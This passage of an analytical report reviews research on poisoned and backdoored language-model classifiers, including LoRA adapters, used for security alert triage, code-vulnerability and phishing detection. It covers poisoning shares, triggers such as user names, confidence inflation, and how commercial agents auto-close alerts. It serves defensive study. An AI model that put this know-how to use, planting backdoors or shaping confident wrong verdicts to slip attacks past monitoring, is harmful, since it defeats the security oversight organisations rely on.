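The first figures count only successful attacks, in which the model wrote the attacker's text in full. So when these backdoors fired, the model almost always produced a long stretch in which every token had a probability above 99%. The false alarm rate varies more. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen CommonsenseQA or something like it before they trained it, which would lead it to assign very high probabilities to ordinary answers too. In one Qwen run on that dataset, with a different attacker's text, the rule flagged 60% of ordinary outputs.

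How steady the model's confidence is seems to matter as well as how high it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the token-by-token condition with an average over the same window, the rule caught about as many attacks, but false alarms on Llama rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on Social IQa and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat. They also checked whether memorised training data produces the same pattern. On ordinary examples from the training set, Llama's average false-alarm rate stayed low, at 0.6% to 2.8% for Social IQa and about 5% for UltraChat.

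Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and training makes three passes over the data, the model sees the attacker's text 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. Their results loosely fit this explanation. Their dataset sizes and numbers of passes imply that the attacker's text appeared about 10,000 times in training on Social IQa, 4,000 times on UltraChat and 1,900 times on CommonsenseQA. Detection was weakest on CommonsenseQA for all three models. It was also the only dataset on which a lower poisoning rate clearly hurt detection, and detection approached 100% there only when the rate reached about 15%. The three datasets differ in other ways, so repetition may not be the whole reason.

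The explanation doesn't fully apply to a classifier. BENIGN is the correct answer to many ordinary prompts, so it appears often in the training data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Poisoning adds a consistent link between the trigger and that word, and the cross-entropy argument accounts for this link better than the number of repetitions does.

The long runs are also weak evidence of how confident the model was in its initial choice to write the command, which is the only kind of choice a classifier makes. Once a model has begun a memorised command, the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, and a run of eleven confident tokens can start after the first token.

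A one-word verdict cannot trigger the rule, because it is far shorter than eleven tokens. Shortening the rule to a single token above 0.99 wouldn't help much, because adapters nobody has tampered with often give their ordinary answers with that much confidence.

### Overconfidence without an attacker

Two recent projects to improve LoRA's calibration first measured how poorly calibrated it was. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained standard rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on six question-answering tasks. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks with the older Llama 2 7B. The training-set sizes below come from Zhang and colleagues.

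| Task | Training questions | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B ECE | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 77.9% | 17.0% | 68.0% | 30.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 64.9% | 26.1% |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 91.7% | 7.0% | 85.2% | 8.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 82.3% | 13.8% | 73.7% | 24.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 87.9% | 9.8% | 77.7% | 9.8% |
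| BoolQ | 9,427 | 89.6% | 8.7% | 85.8% | 7.4% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how confident the wrong answers were. Suppose the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, which fits how both papers describe the problem. Its average confidence is then its accuracy plus its ECE. Correct answers can't have more than 100% confidence, so the excess has to come from the wrong ones:

average confidence in wrong answers ≥ ECE / (1 − accuracy)

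For Llama 3.1, this gives an average confidence in wrong answers of at least 77% to 86%, depending on which of the six tasks is measured. For Llama 2, the minimum ranges from 44% on OpenBookQA to 96% on the small WinoGrande set, where the model got 32% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 30.8%. On that task, the model was typically nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, even without an attacker. Lin and colleagues list label smoothing of 0.1 among the settings common to all their methods and used early stopping throughout, but these measures didn't prevent the overconfidence.

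Small training sets seem to make overconfidence worse, though the difficulty of the task matters too. ARC Easy and the medium WinoGrande set are almost the same size, but the ECE is about two to three times as high on WinoGrande. When Zhang and colleagues merged related tasks into sets of 8,000 to 21,000 questions, calibration generally improved, but they warn that this doesn't prove the extra data caused the improvement. Lelle used 546 prompts, fewer than in any of these sets. His adapters were also much more accurate than most of the models in the table, which left fewer ordinary mistakes that could be confident.

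Newer base models may be better calibrated. With Qwen3-14B, Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 4.3% for standard LoRA on ARC Challenge and 5.0% on OpenBookQA. But a low ECE is only partly reassuring, because the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout can't exceed its error rate. If such a model is right 96% of the time, its ECE will be at most 4%, even if it is completely certain of every wrong answer.

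The poor calibration more likely comes from fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset than from LoRA itself. Another calibration study, *HypeLoRA*, finds LoRA calibrated about as well as full fine-tuning. This is compatible with the table, because Zhang, Lin and their colleagues compared standard LoRA with adapters designed for better calibration. LoRA can do worse than those adapters and still do no worse than full fine-tuning.

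Overconfidence gets worse on unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 adapters on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and tested them on law questions. Accuracy was 37% and the ECE was 35%, which implies an average confidence of about 73%. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 on 102 college physics questions and got 42% accuracy with an ECE of 38%, or about 81% confidence. Intruders change their methods, so a security classifier will regularly face inputs unlike its training data. If it behaves like these models, it will often be badly overconfident on those inputs.

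When a poisoned adapter labels an attack "benign" with 99% confidence, some of that confidence may come from the trigger and some from ordinary overfitting, which makes it harder to say what the attacker contributes. Researchers could separate the two by running the same malicious inputs through a clean adapter and a poisoned one, with and without the trigger, and comparing the score gaps. Until someone does this for alert triage, the reasonable guess is that the attacker mainly causes the wrong label on chosen inputs and that normal training on a small dataset produces much of the confidence, so the attacker may not need to do anything to raise it.

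### Would better calibration help?

Both projects reduced ECE by averaging the predictions of several random versions of an adapter. Zhang and colleagues treat a rank-8 adapter as eight components, learn a probability of keeping each one, and average the predictions from ten random selections. This cut the ECE on the small WinoGrande set from 17.0% to 7.8% with Llama 3.1. Lin and colleagues instead draw random versions of the matrices A and B, which cut the ECE on the same task from 30.8% to 4.9% with Llama 2.

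Neither project tested its method on a poisoned adapter. Averaging might make a backdoor's predictions less confident if the backdoor depends on only one or two components, since some of the random selections would leave them out. But the selection probabilities are learned. If the training data contain the trigger, the components that carry the backdoor help reduce the loss, so training could make them more likely to be selected. The producer also decides whether to train an adapter this way.

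A deployer can apply temperature scaling to a finished adapter by choosing a single number T on labelled data and dividing every score by it. The predicted labels stay the same, and the confidences shrink when T is above 1. In Lin and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 30.8% to 12.8% on the small WinoGrande set and from 26.1% to 4.6% on ARC Challenge.

The effect of temperature scaling on a backdoor depends on how wide the gap is. With T = 2, a gap of 5.1 shrinks to 2.55, so confidence falls from 99.4% to 93% and the alert goes to an analyst. A triggered gap of 10 shrinks to 5, which still gives 99.3% confidence, so the alert is closed. The deployer would normally choose T using ordinary data, which doesn't show how wide triggered gaps are. Scaling also pushes many correct "benign" verdicts below the threshold. If the company lowers the threshold to regain the labour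 savings, it undoes most of the protection.

### Attacks on confidence itself

Some attacks change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to plant a backdoor of this kind in four language models with 7 to 34 billion weights. They trained the models on 2,000 six-option multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. On triggered questions, training pushed the model towards giving all six options equal probability, about 17% each. A second term in the loss kept the original answer slightly more probable than the others.

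When the trigger was a short piece of text, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models and 97.2% of the time on the fourth, Yi-34B. This criterion was lenient, since any increase in uncertainty counted as a success. The attack mostly still worked on new material. On biomedical questions, the success rate fell to 57% for Mistral 7B but stayed high for the other three models.

This attack makes a model underconfident, so in alert triage, harmless alerts that the system would normally close would fall below the threshold and go to analysts. An attacker might want that as a distraction, but every real attack would go to analysts too, so the method wouldn't hide an intrusion. The experiment does show that a LoRA adapter can learn a rule for confidence separate from its rule for labels. Zeng and colleagues chose a flat distribution as their target, but there is no obvious reason a similar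 method couldn't raise confidence instead. That would probably be easier, since ordinary cross-entropy training already pushes confidence up.

Other attacks alter a model's inputs instead of the model itself. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made small changes to images that altered a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. They tested two common types of image classifier on datasets that included traffic signs. Three versions of the attack lower, raise or randomise confidence. A fourth, in theory the most damaging, raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

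They prove an upper limit for that last version. If a classifier with K labels has accuracy q, the worst possible ECE is

1 − q/K

Let q be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of labels. Wrong answers are a share 1 − q of the total and contribute at most 1 − q, when their confidence is 100%. Right answers contribute at most q(1 − 1/K), because their confidence can't fall below 1/K. The limit is the sum of the two, 1 − q/K, which is 52% for a two-label classifier with 96% accuracy.

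An attack that only raises confidence can increase the ECE far less. If the same classifier gave every answer with 100% confidence, its ECE would be only 4%, which is its error rate. A calibration test on ordinary data could therefore catch inflated confidence in a mediocre classifier but miss it in a good one, particularly with only about a hundred test examples. Missing it matters because inflated confidence pushes existing mistakes past a closing threshold.

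Obadinma and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that are closer to this danger. A 2021 attack altered inputs to move wrong predictions further from the boundary between labels, which makes the model more confident in them. A 2023 attack poisoned the training data so that the model became highly confident around chosen inputs unlike those it was meant to handle. The 2023 attack more closely resembles a manipulated adapter because the attacker acts during training and doesn't have to adjust each input afterwards.

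### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs whose score gap is on the wrong side of zero. Automatic closing depends on the share beyond the confidence threshold, which can be much smaller. Suppose the gaps on triggered injections follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The attack then succeeds 99.6% of the time, but only 53% of the injections exceed a 98% confidence threshold. If the average is 8 instead, the success rate rounds to 100% and 99.7% exceed the threshold. A test on 60 injections could easily show 60 successes in either case.

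Lelle's adapters trained with 25 and 50 poisoned examples both reached a 100% success rate, so the labels don't distinguish them. The cross-entropy argument suggests that the adapter trained with 50 had wider gaps, which could determine whether a real system would have closed half of the alerts or nearly all of them.

The weaker backdoors are easier to interpret. When about half of the triggered injections get through, the typical gap between the two labels' scores is close to zero, and many of the successes are probably narrow enough that a 98% threshold would send them to an analyst. An attacker who relies on automatic closing therefore needs a stronger backdoor than the success rate alone would suggest, which probably takes more poisoned examples or longer training. It is unknown how much more any of these adapters would need. A researcher who repeats the experiment could find out easily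 by saving the scores for both labels, which the model already computes for every verdict.

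## What happens when a poisoned model reads alerts, emails or code?

A poisoned classifier can label nearly every attack the attacker cares about as harmless, but an unpoisoned one may already miss many of the same attacks. The harm from poisoning is the increase in missed attacks, which is large in some experiments on security data and unclear in the experiment that most resembles alert triage.

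### One user's alerts

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagine a team that protects critical infrastructure and runs a language model on its own machines to screen security alerts. About 90% of the alerts need no investigation. The team finds a fine-tuned version of its model that scores better on a security benchmark and switches to it. Whoever tuned that version trained it to dismiss alerts from a user called Alice.

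To test the idea, they made 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user name, a label and a short text, such as a report that the password-stealing tool Mimikatz.exe was running on a computer. They used nine-tenths of the alerts for training and the rest for testing. They also made 200 malicious alerts from Alice and labelled them all benign. They added half of these to the original data, then split the resulting poisoned dataset of 1,100 alerts in the same proportions. They used the other half to test whether the model dismissed Alice's alerts.

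Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, were tuned with the output layer cut to two tokens during training, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
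| Qwen3 4B | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's alerts and scored more than four times as high as the untuned models. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poison created a perfectly reliable backdoor in a model that otherwise looked like a big improvement. But a program that answered "benign" to everything would also dismiss all of Alice's alerts and would score about 85% on the ordinary data, slightly more than either poisoned model.

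The scores give some reason to suspect that the poisoned models were calling every alert benign. A tenth of the poisoned dataset is 110 alerts, and two different models scored 82.7%, which is 91 correct out of 110. The untuned Qwen scored 17.3%, which is 19 out of 110. If 19 of the alerts were malicious, a model would score 82.7% by calling everything benign and 17.3% by calling everything malicious. The untuned Qwen never called one of Alice's alerts benign, so it may well have called everything malicious. However, the figures don't all fit one test set, since the untuned Llama's 18.0% is not a whole number of alerts out of 110.

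A working backdoor could also produce 82.7% accuracy. About ten of the 110 test alerts should have come from Alice. If the scoring used their true labels, a backdoored model would get those ten wrong, so it would have got a fairly good 91 of the other 100 right. The miss rate for malicious alerts from other users would show whether the backdoor worked, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report it. A rate near 100% would mean that the models had stopped flagging attacks from any user, while a rate near 20% for Llama would mean that the poisoning had specifically affected Alice's alerts.

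The dataset contained enough poison that the model could plausibly have learned to favour "benign" for other users' alerts too. Alice's alerts made up only 9% of the poisoned dataset but 40% of its malicious alerts. A model that made little use of user names would therefore have been trained on similar texts labelled malicious 60% of the time and benign 40% of the time.

The model's confidence would have helped to tell the explanations apart. In the poisoned dataset, 950 of the 1,100 alerts were labelled benign. A model that had learned only this proportion would minimise its loss by giving "benign" a probability of about 86% every time, so a system that closed alerts only at 98% confidence would send all of them to an analyst. If the model had instead learned that Alice's alerts are always benign, it would be much more confident about hers. The probability was easy to compute from the two-token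 output, but the results include only the labels.

### How much the poison added

Clean fine-tuning alone raised Qwen's miss rate on Alice's alerts from zero to 71%, and poisoning raised it to 100%. Llama's miss rate was 20% after clean fine-tuning and 100% after poisoning. Karlsen and Eilertsen suggest that Qwen had an inherent difficulty with Alice's alerts, but it may have missed other users' attacks just as often. If a test set of 100 ordinary alerts contained about 15 attacks, missing them at the clean fine-tuned rates would account for 11 of Qwen's 14 errors and three of Llama's four.

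Fine-tuning on mostly benign alerts can thus turn a model that raises too many alarms into one that raises too few, even if nobody tampers with the data. Some general models start out better than these two. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested untampered commercial models on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks and scored 96% overall. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75%, and 18 of its 25 errors were false alarms.

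The poisoned Llama was 13 points less accurate than the clean version, a drop that a team with both models would almost certainly notice. The imagined team can compare the poisoned model only with the untuned one, so it sees an improvement. But the team would soon notice a model that dismissed everything in daily work, because the number of alerts passed on would drop from the usual few hundred to zero. A backdoor limited to Alice would be much harder to notice.

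Karlsen and Eilertsen trained with Unsloth, a library often used for LoRA, but they don't say whether they used LoRA, so their result is evidence about fine-tuned models in general. They also didn't connect the models to software that closes alerts, and leave that for future work.

They acknowledge that their alerts all have the same simple structure and that real logs are far more varied. Real alerts also seem harder to classify. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike trained a model on human-labelled Windows detections, and it reached 82.6% accuracy. With about one verdict in six already wrong, a few extra misses involving a single user would be easy to overlook.

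Khanna and colleagues also found that reasoning in text before the verdict made the probabilities of the label words less useful for automated triage. That makes sense, because a model that has just argued for "benign" will probably give that word a high probability whether or not the argument is sound. They trained a separate model to read the reasoning and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. At the high-confidence setting used for automatic decisions, the complete system improved recall by 43.0% for benign detections and 18.3% for malicious ones, compared with a model that gave its label directly. If a deployer uses such a second model, a poisoned adapter has to produce both the wrong label and reasoning that leads the second model to rate that label as likely to be correct.

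### Vulnerable code

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, added each trigger to vulnerable code and measured how often a model trained without poison called the code safe. This control gives the attack success rate that ordinary errors alone would produce, which makes the effect of poison easier to see.

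They used CodeBERT, a fairly small language model for code, to judge whether C or C++ functions contained a vulnerability. The attacker could add poisoned examples to the training set of 21,854 functions but had no control over the model or the training process. All five triggers changed the text of a function without changing what it did. For example, one added an "if" statement whose condition is never true, and another renamed the function.

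The table shows the share of vulnerable functions containing the trigger that the model classified as safe. A poison share of 0.1% is about 22 functions, and 0.5% is about 109. In the "random" columns, the attacker poisoned randomly chosen functions. In the "selected" columns, the attacker poisoned the functions in which the trigger most raised a practice model's probability of "safe".

| Trigger | No poison | 0.1%, random | 0.1%, selected | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected |
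|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Randomly generated idle statement | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Number rewritten as an expression | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% | 84.5% | 87.2% |

The 60.6% success rate is only about four points higher than the rate in the "no poison" column, so most of it isn't due to the backdoor. With 109 randomly chosen examples, the poison added between 26 and 48 points, depending on the trigger, so those backdoors clearly worked. Average accuracy on ordinary code stayed within 0.6 points of the unpoisoned model's 63.1%.

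An accuracy of 63.1% is low for a task with two answers. An attacker could slip a vulnerable function past this model more often than not without poisoning anything, so a team that relied on it would already have a serious problem. Ni and colleagues show that a code classifier can do much better on a narrower task. Their best model, set so that one in five of its warnings was false, missed only 0.8% of the exploitable reports. They fully fine-tuned that model and didn't poison it. Making a model that good miss most triggered reports would do much more damage than doing the same to CodeBERT.

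Lee and colleagues ran a second test that gives some idea of what poison does to a more accurate model. The model had to decide whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing, and the attacker wanted it to label matching pairs as different. An unpoisoned model made this mistake on about 8% of triggered pairs. With the never-true condition as the trigger, about 160 randomly chosen poisoned pairs in a training set of 80,000 raised the rate to 96%. With 80 pairs, the rate averaged 60% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points over five runs. Choosing the 80 pairs more carefully raised the average to 94%.

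Careful selection also worked when the attacker's practice model differed from the victim's. The success rate then fell by at most 3 points.

### A number or a share?

Lelle's experiments left open whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set. These results suggest that it does. Lelle's adapter needed about 25 poisoned examples, or 4.4% of its training set. CodeBERT's training set was about 40 times as large, but 109 examples were enough for a strong backdoor with most triggers. A 4.4% share would have been nearly 1,000.

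Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451 were sometimes enough to plant a backdoor in a model that summarizes code. The risk rose when the model trained on small batches, which is common when memory is limited. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the model and the clean training data grow.

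An adapter trained on 50,000 alerts might therefore need tens or hundreds of poisoned examples, rather than the 2,000 that a 4% share would imply. This is a rough guess, because the experiments used different models, tasks and triggers, and only Lelle's isolated LoRA. A company that collects alerts from many sources would have trouble finding 100 bad rows among 50,000 by reading samples.

### Network traffic and malware

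Researchers have also poisoned intrusion and malware detectors, though the studies below appear to concern other kinds of machine-learning model. These studies are mainly useful for showing how poison can reach security data.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes backdoors in deep-learning systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. The attacker contributed only benign traffic with the trigger, and a poison share of 1% or less was enough. Checking the labels would probably not have revealed the poison, because the traffic was benign. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's dataset, by contrast, a reviewer who saw Mimikatz.exe labelled benign 100 times for the same user would have good reason to question the labels.

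Traffic detectors are difficult to poison because the trigger must consist of valid network packets and remain detectable after software converts those packets into numbers for the model. A file name used as a trigger avoids both problems when it is copied word for word into the text of an alert.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo and waits for someone to train an intrusion detector on it. The attacker might also bribe or infiltrate a company that labels data for others. The same methods would work against someone who trains a LoRA adapter, and the adapter would be manipulated even though no outsider had touched the adapter itself.

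Attackers can also poison malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), the attacker exploits files whose antivirus label has flipped, so that the detector learns the mistake. The researchers chose 30 malicious files for the detector to pass and 30 harmless ones for it to flag. The clean detectors had classified all 60 correctly, so any later error on these files was new. The researchers report that the attack worked when Microsoft Defender supplied all the labels. They also tested it with labels combined from 13 antivirus programs.

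An alert classifier could have the same weakness. Having people label alerts is expensive, so a company may train its adapter on labels from the tools it already uses. Anyone who can repeatedly fool those tools can then influence the adapter without access to the company's training files.

### When the base model carries the backdoor

A team that trains its own adapter on carefully checked alerts can still end up with a backdoor if someone has tampered with the base model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning removes such backdoors from BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. After LoRA tuning, the backdoors usually still worked nearly 100% of the time. One tuned RoBERTa model classified 95.7% of clean film reviews correctly, but its backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. The tasks were judging sentiment and grammar, so the results don't directly measure what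 would happen with security alerts.

A backdoor in the base model can plausibly survive LoRA tuning, since LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged and training on clean examples without the trigger puts little pressure on the adapter to cancel the backdoor. A deployer can rule out a substituted file by checking the base model against a published hash, but this check can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the published model.

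### Emails without any poison

LoRA-tuned models can misclassify emails even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 2,500 phishing emails and 2,500 legitimate ones. Validation accuracy was 90.9% for Llama 2 7B, 93.3% for Llama 3 8B and 83.7% for WizardLM-2 7B. BERT, tuned without LoRA, reached 98.6%.

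These scores may overstate how well the models recognise phishing. The phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024, while the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron and dated from the early 2000s. A model could separate the two groups fairly well by learning what an Enron email looks like. In a smaller test with 20 emails of each kind, the baseline Llama models caught only 8 and 6 of the phishing emails but classified all the legitimate ones correctly, which Kuikel and colleagues see as a possible bias towards "legitimate". Without a baseline for comparison, researchers testing a poisoned model could easily mistake such a bias for the effect of a backdoor.

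In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) at a US Navy research centre looked more closely at what such adapters learn. They used QLoRA, which stores the base model's weights in 4 bits each to save memory and trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on top. For each of three base models, they trained one adapter only on Enron emails and another on a mixture of Enron emails, an older spam collection and more recent phishing emails.

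The table gives F1 scores averaged over both labels. Each adapter was tested on new emails from the same source or mixture as its training data.

| Base model | Enron, untuned | Enron, tuned on Enron | Mixture, untuned | Mixture, tuned on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

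Llama did reasonably well when trained only on Enron's emails, but on the mixture it gained just 0.07 over the untuned model. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A deployer therefore couldn't have predicted from the Enron scores which adapter would perform best on varied mail. Performance in these tests depended heavily on the base model and the data. Bobe and colleagues planned to also test the Enron-only adapters on the other two collections, but they publish no separate scores, so their figures don't show how far an adapter's accuracy falls on emails from a source outside its training data.

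The best model, Gemma trained on the mixture, failed mostly by passing professional-looking newsletters that the dataset counts as spam. When Bobe and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the verdict on one of them, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed it towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They conclude that the adapter had learned to treat a formal business style as a sign of legitimacy. Nobody planted this rule, but an attacker could exploit it much like a backdoor by writing phishing emails in the style of a corporate newsletter.

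They also measured confidence, using the probability of the answer's first token. They had the same Gemma model check 54,743 emails and flag each one where it disagreed with the dataset's label with more than 91% confidence. It flagged 9,834 emails (18%), which it predicted were spam but were labeled legitimate in the dataset. Some of the labels were plainly wrong, including one on an email that opened like an advance-fee scam. But nobody checked most of the flagged emails by hand, so the number of the model's confident mistakes is unknown.

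The figure is also hard to reconcile with the model's test score. Gemma was right on 91.3% of the mixed test emails, so it disagreed with fewer than 9% of their labels across all confidence levels. It should not disagree with twice that share at high confidence on emails from the same collections, unless the check differed from the test in some important way. Even if the model were wrong about every flagged email, the errors would be false alarms, which would waste an analyst's time but would not let phishing through.

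Unpoisoned classifiers can have weaknesses that are even easier to exploit. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) trained BERT and GPT-2 on Enron emails, and after two passes over the data the models missed only about 1% of spam. The researchers inserted "magic words" or sentences into spam emails. Some of these stopped the models from flagging any spam when placed at the start of the email, but were less effective further in.

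An attacker may find it easier to search for a phrase like this than to poison an adapter, especially with enough access to test many phrases. However, an attacker who poisons an adapter can be surer that the trigger works.

### The experiments compared

The table below covers the three poisoning experiments on language models that classify security data, with the best phishing adapter for comparison. Misses are malicious inputs labelled harmless. The row for Lee and colleagues gives the range over their five triggers with randomly chosen poison.

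The results of the three poisoning experiments don't include the model's confidence in its wrong verdicts or how a triage system would have handled them. The simulated triage system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) closes an alert when a model classifies it as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, or at least 0.9 in a stricter version.

| Experiment | LoRA | Share of poison | Clean accuracy | Misses without trigger | Misses with trigger | Misses with trigger, unpoisoned model | Confidence reported | Decisions tested |
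|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (Lelle) | Yes | 4.4% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 1.7% | No | No |
| Process alerts, Llama 3.1 8B (Karlsen and Eilertsen) | Not stated | 9.1% | 82.7% | Not reported | 100% | 20% | No | No |
| Process alerts, Qwen3 4B (Karlsen and Eilertsen) | Not stated | 9.1% | 82.7% | Not reported | 100% | 71% | No | No |
| Vulnerable code, CodeBERT (Lee and colleagues) | Not stated | 0.5% | About 63% | Not reported | 85–99% | 51–63% | No | No |
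| Phishing, Gemma 2 9B (Bobe and colleagues) | Yes (QLoRA) | None | 91.3% | Not reported | No trigger | No trigger | In part | No |

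## How does a wrong verdict become a missed attack?

A wrong "benign" verdict becomes a missed attack when nobody looks at the alert again and the same attack leaves no other alert open. Software may close the alert, or an analyst may accept the verdict. How often this happens depends as much on the system around the adapter as on the adapter.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose a system automatically closes every alert that the model labels benign with enough confidence. The expected number of attacks it misses because of a backdoored adapter is

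missed attacks = N × P(benign | trigger) × P(confident | benign, trigger) × P(no other alert | closed)

N is the number of attacks in some period that raise an alert containing the trigger. P(benign | trigger) is the attack success rate, the share of those alerts labeled benign. P(confident | benign, trigger) is the share of those wrong verdicts that reach the closing threshold. P(no other alert | closed) is the chance that no other open alert reveals the attack after the alert is closed.

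In a hypothetical example, five such attacks happen in a year. The model labels 95% of their triggered alerts benign, 90% of those verdicts reach the threshold, and 40% of the attacks leave no other alert open. The expected number of missed attacks is 5 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 1.7. If only 20% of the wrong verdicts reach the threshold, the expected number falls to about 0.4, although the attack success rate is still 95%.

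A clean adapter would miss some attacks too. If it labelled 10% of the same alerts as benign and half of those verdicts reached the threshold, it would miss 0.1 of the five attacks on average, and the backdoor would account for the other 1.6 misses.

The last probability is the hardest to estimate, because one attack often raises several alerts. In the example, the system closes 85.5% of alerts that contain the trigger (0.95 × 0.9). If an attack raises three such alerts and the system's errors are independent, it closes all three 63% of the time. Errors on similar texts are probably correlated, which would bring the figure closer to 85.5%. But if only one of the three contains the trigger, and the system closes each of the others 10% of the time, it closes all three less than 1% of the time. An attacker therefore gains a lot from a trigger that appears in every alert, as a user name might.

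A missed attack becomes a breach only if the intruder reaches something valuable, and other defences may prevent that. Some attacks also succeed even though analysts see the alert, because the analysts respond too late. The number of breaches the adapter adds is therefore the number of missed attacks multiplied by how much going unnoticed raises an attack's chance of success. If unnoticed attacks succeed 50% of the time and noticed ones 20%, 1.7 missed attacks cause about 0.5 extra breaches.

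### How deployed products close alerts

Some commercial products already close alerts without human review. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Security Alert Triage Agent in its Defender security software resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it classifies the alert as malicious. The documentation doesn't mention a confidence threshold for this rule. In a system that works this way, every wrong "benign" verdict closes an alert, so an attacker only needs to change the verdict.

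The agent handles emails that employees report as suspicious and, in a preview version, some cloud and identity alerts, including possible web shells and attempts to guess passwords across many accounts. Microsoft estimates that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations, so the agent resolves most of what it reads. Analysts who have a reason to check a resolved incident can still look it up, read the agent's explanation and change its classification, but without such a reason they would not review it.

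Google's security platform lets customers include confidence in the rule for closing alerts. In an example from Google's *Agentic Automation* guide, a false-positive verdict with high confidence closes the alert, while one with low or medium confidence sends it to an analyst. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says the agent also ends an investigation early if the initial assessment classifies the alert as low risk. A wrong assessment would then prevent the later searches that might have corrected it.

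CrowdStrike's triage agent supplies a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation, and customers set their own criteria for closing alerts. Splunk's agent only makes recommendations and never changes an alert's fields. But Splunk suggests that analysts use these recommendations to quickly close findings the agent identified as harmless with high confidence, so a confident error could still lead an analyst to close a finding about a real attack.

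These are the vendors' own agents, and none of these descriptions involves a customer loading a downloaded adapter. A manipulated adapter is a more direct risk to a company that builds its own triage system with similar rules.

Khanna and colleagues give the clearest account of how a company might choose the threshold. They worked with analysts at a large security operations centre, who were comfortable with closing detections automatically if 98% of those closed were truly benign. This target applies to precision across the closed detections, not to the confidence of any single verdict. The researchers chose their models using two weeks of validation data, on which the high-confidence setting met the target. On the following week's test data, precision fell to 90.8%. Without any tampering, 9.2% of the closed detections were malicious, compared with the 2% the analysts had accepted.

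CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents the test results under the heading of 98% precision and describes the extra closures as safe. This is too generous because the system met the 98% target only on the earlier data. A threshold that drifts this much within weeks gives deployers little assurance about unusual inputs.

In this system, the confidence score comes from the second model, which checks the reasoning. Khanna and colleagues trained that model with LoRA, so an attacker could alter its adapter too. If the altered model gave high confidence to wrong "benign" verdicts on chosen inputs, the system would close those alerts even though the classifier had not been altered.

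The pressure to automate is strong. Khanna and colleagues estimate that an analyst spends about an hour on each detection, so the 42,686 detections in their one-week test set would require more than 1,000 full-time analysts.

### What untampered models lost in a simulation

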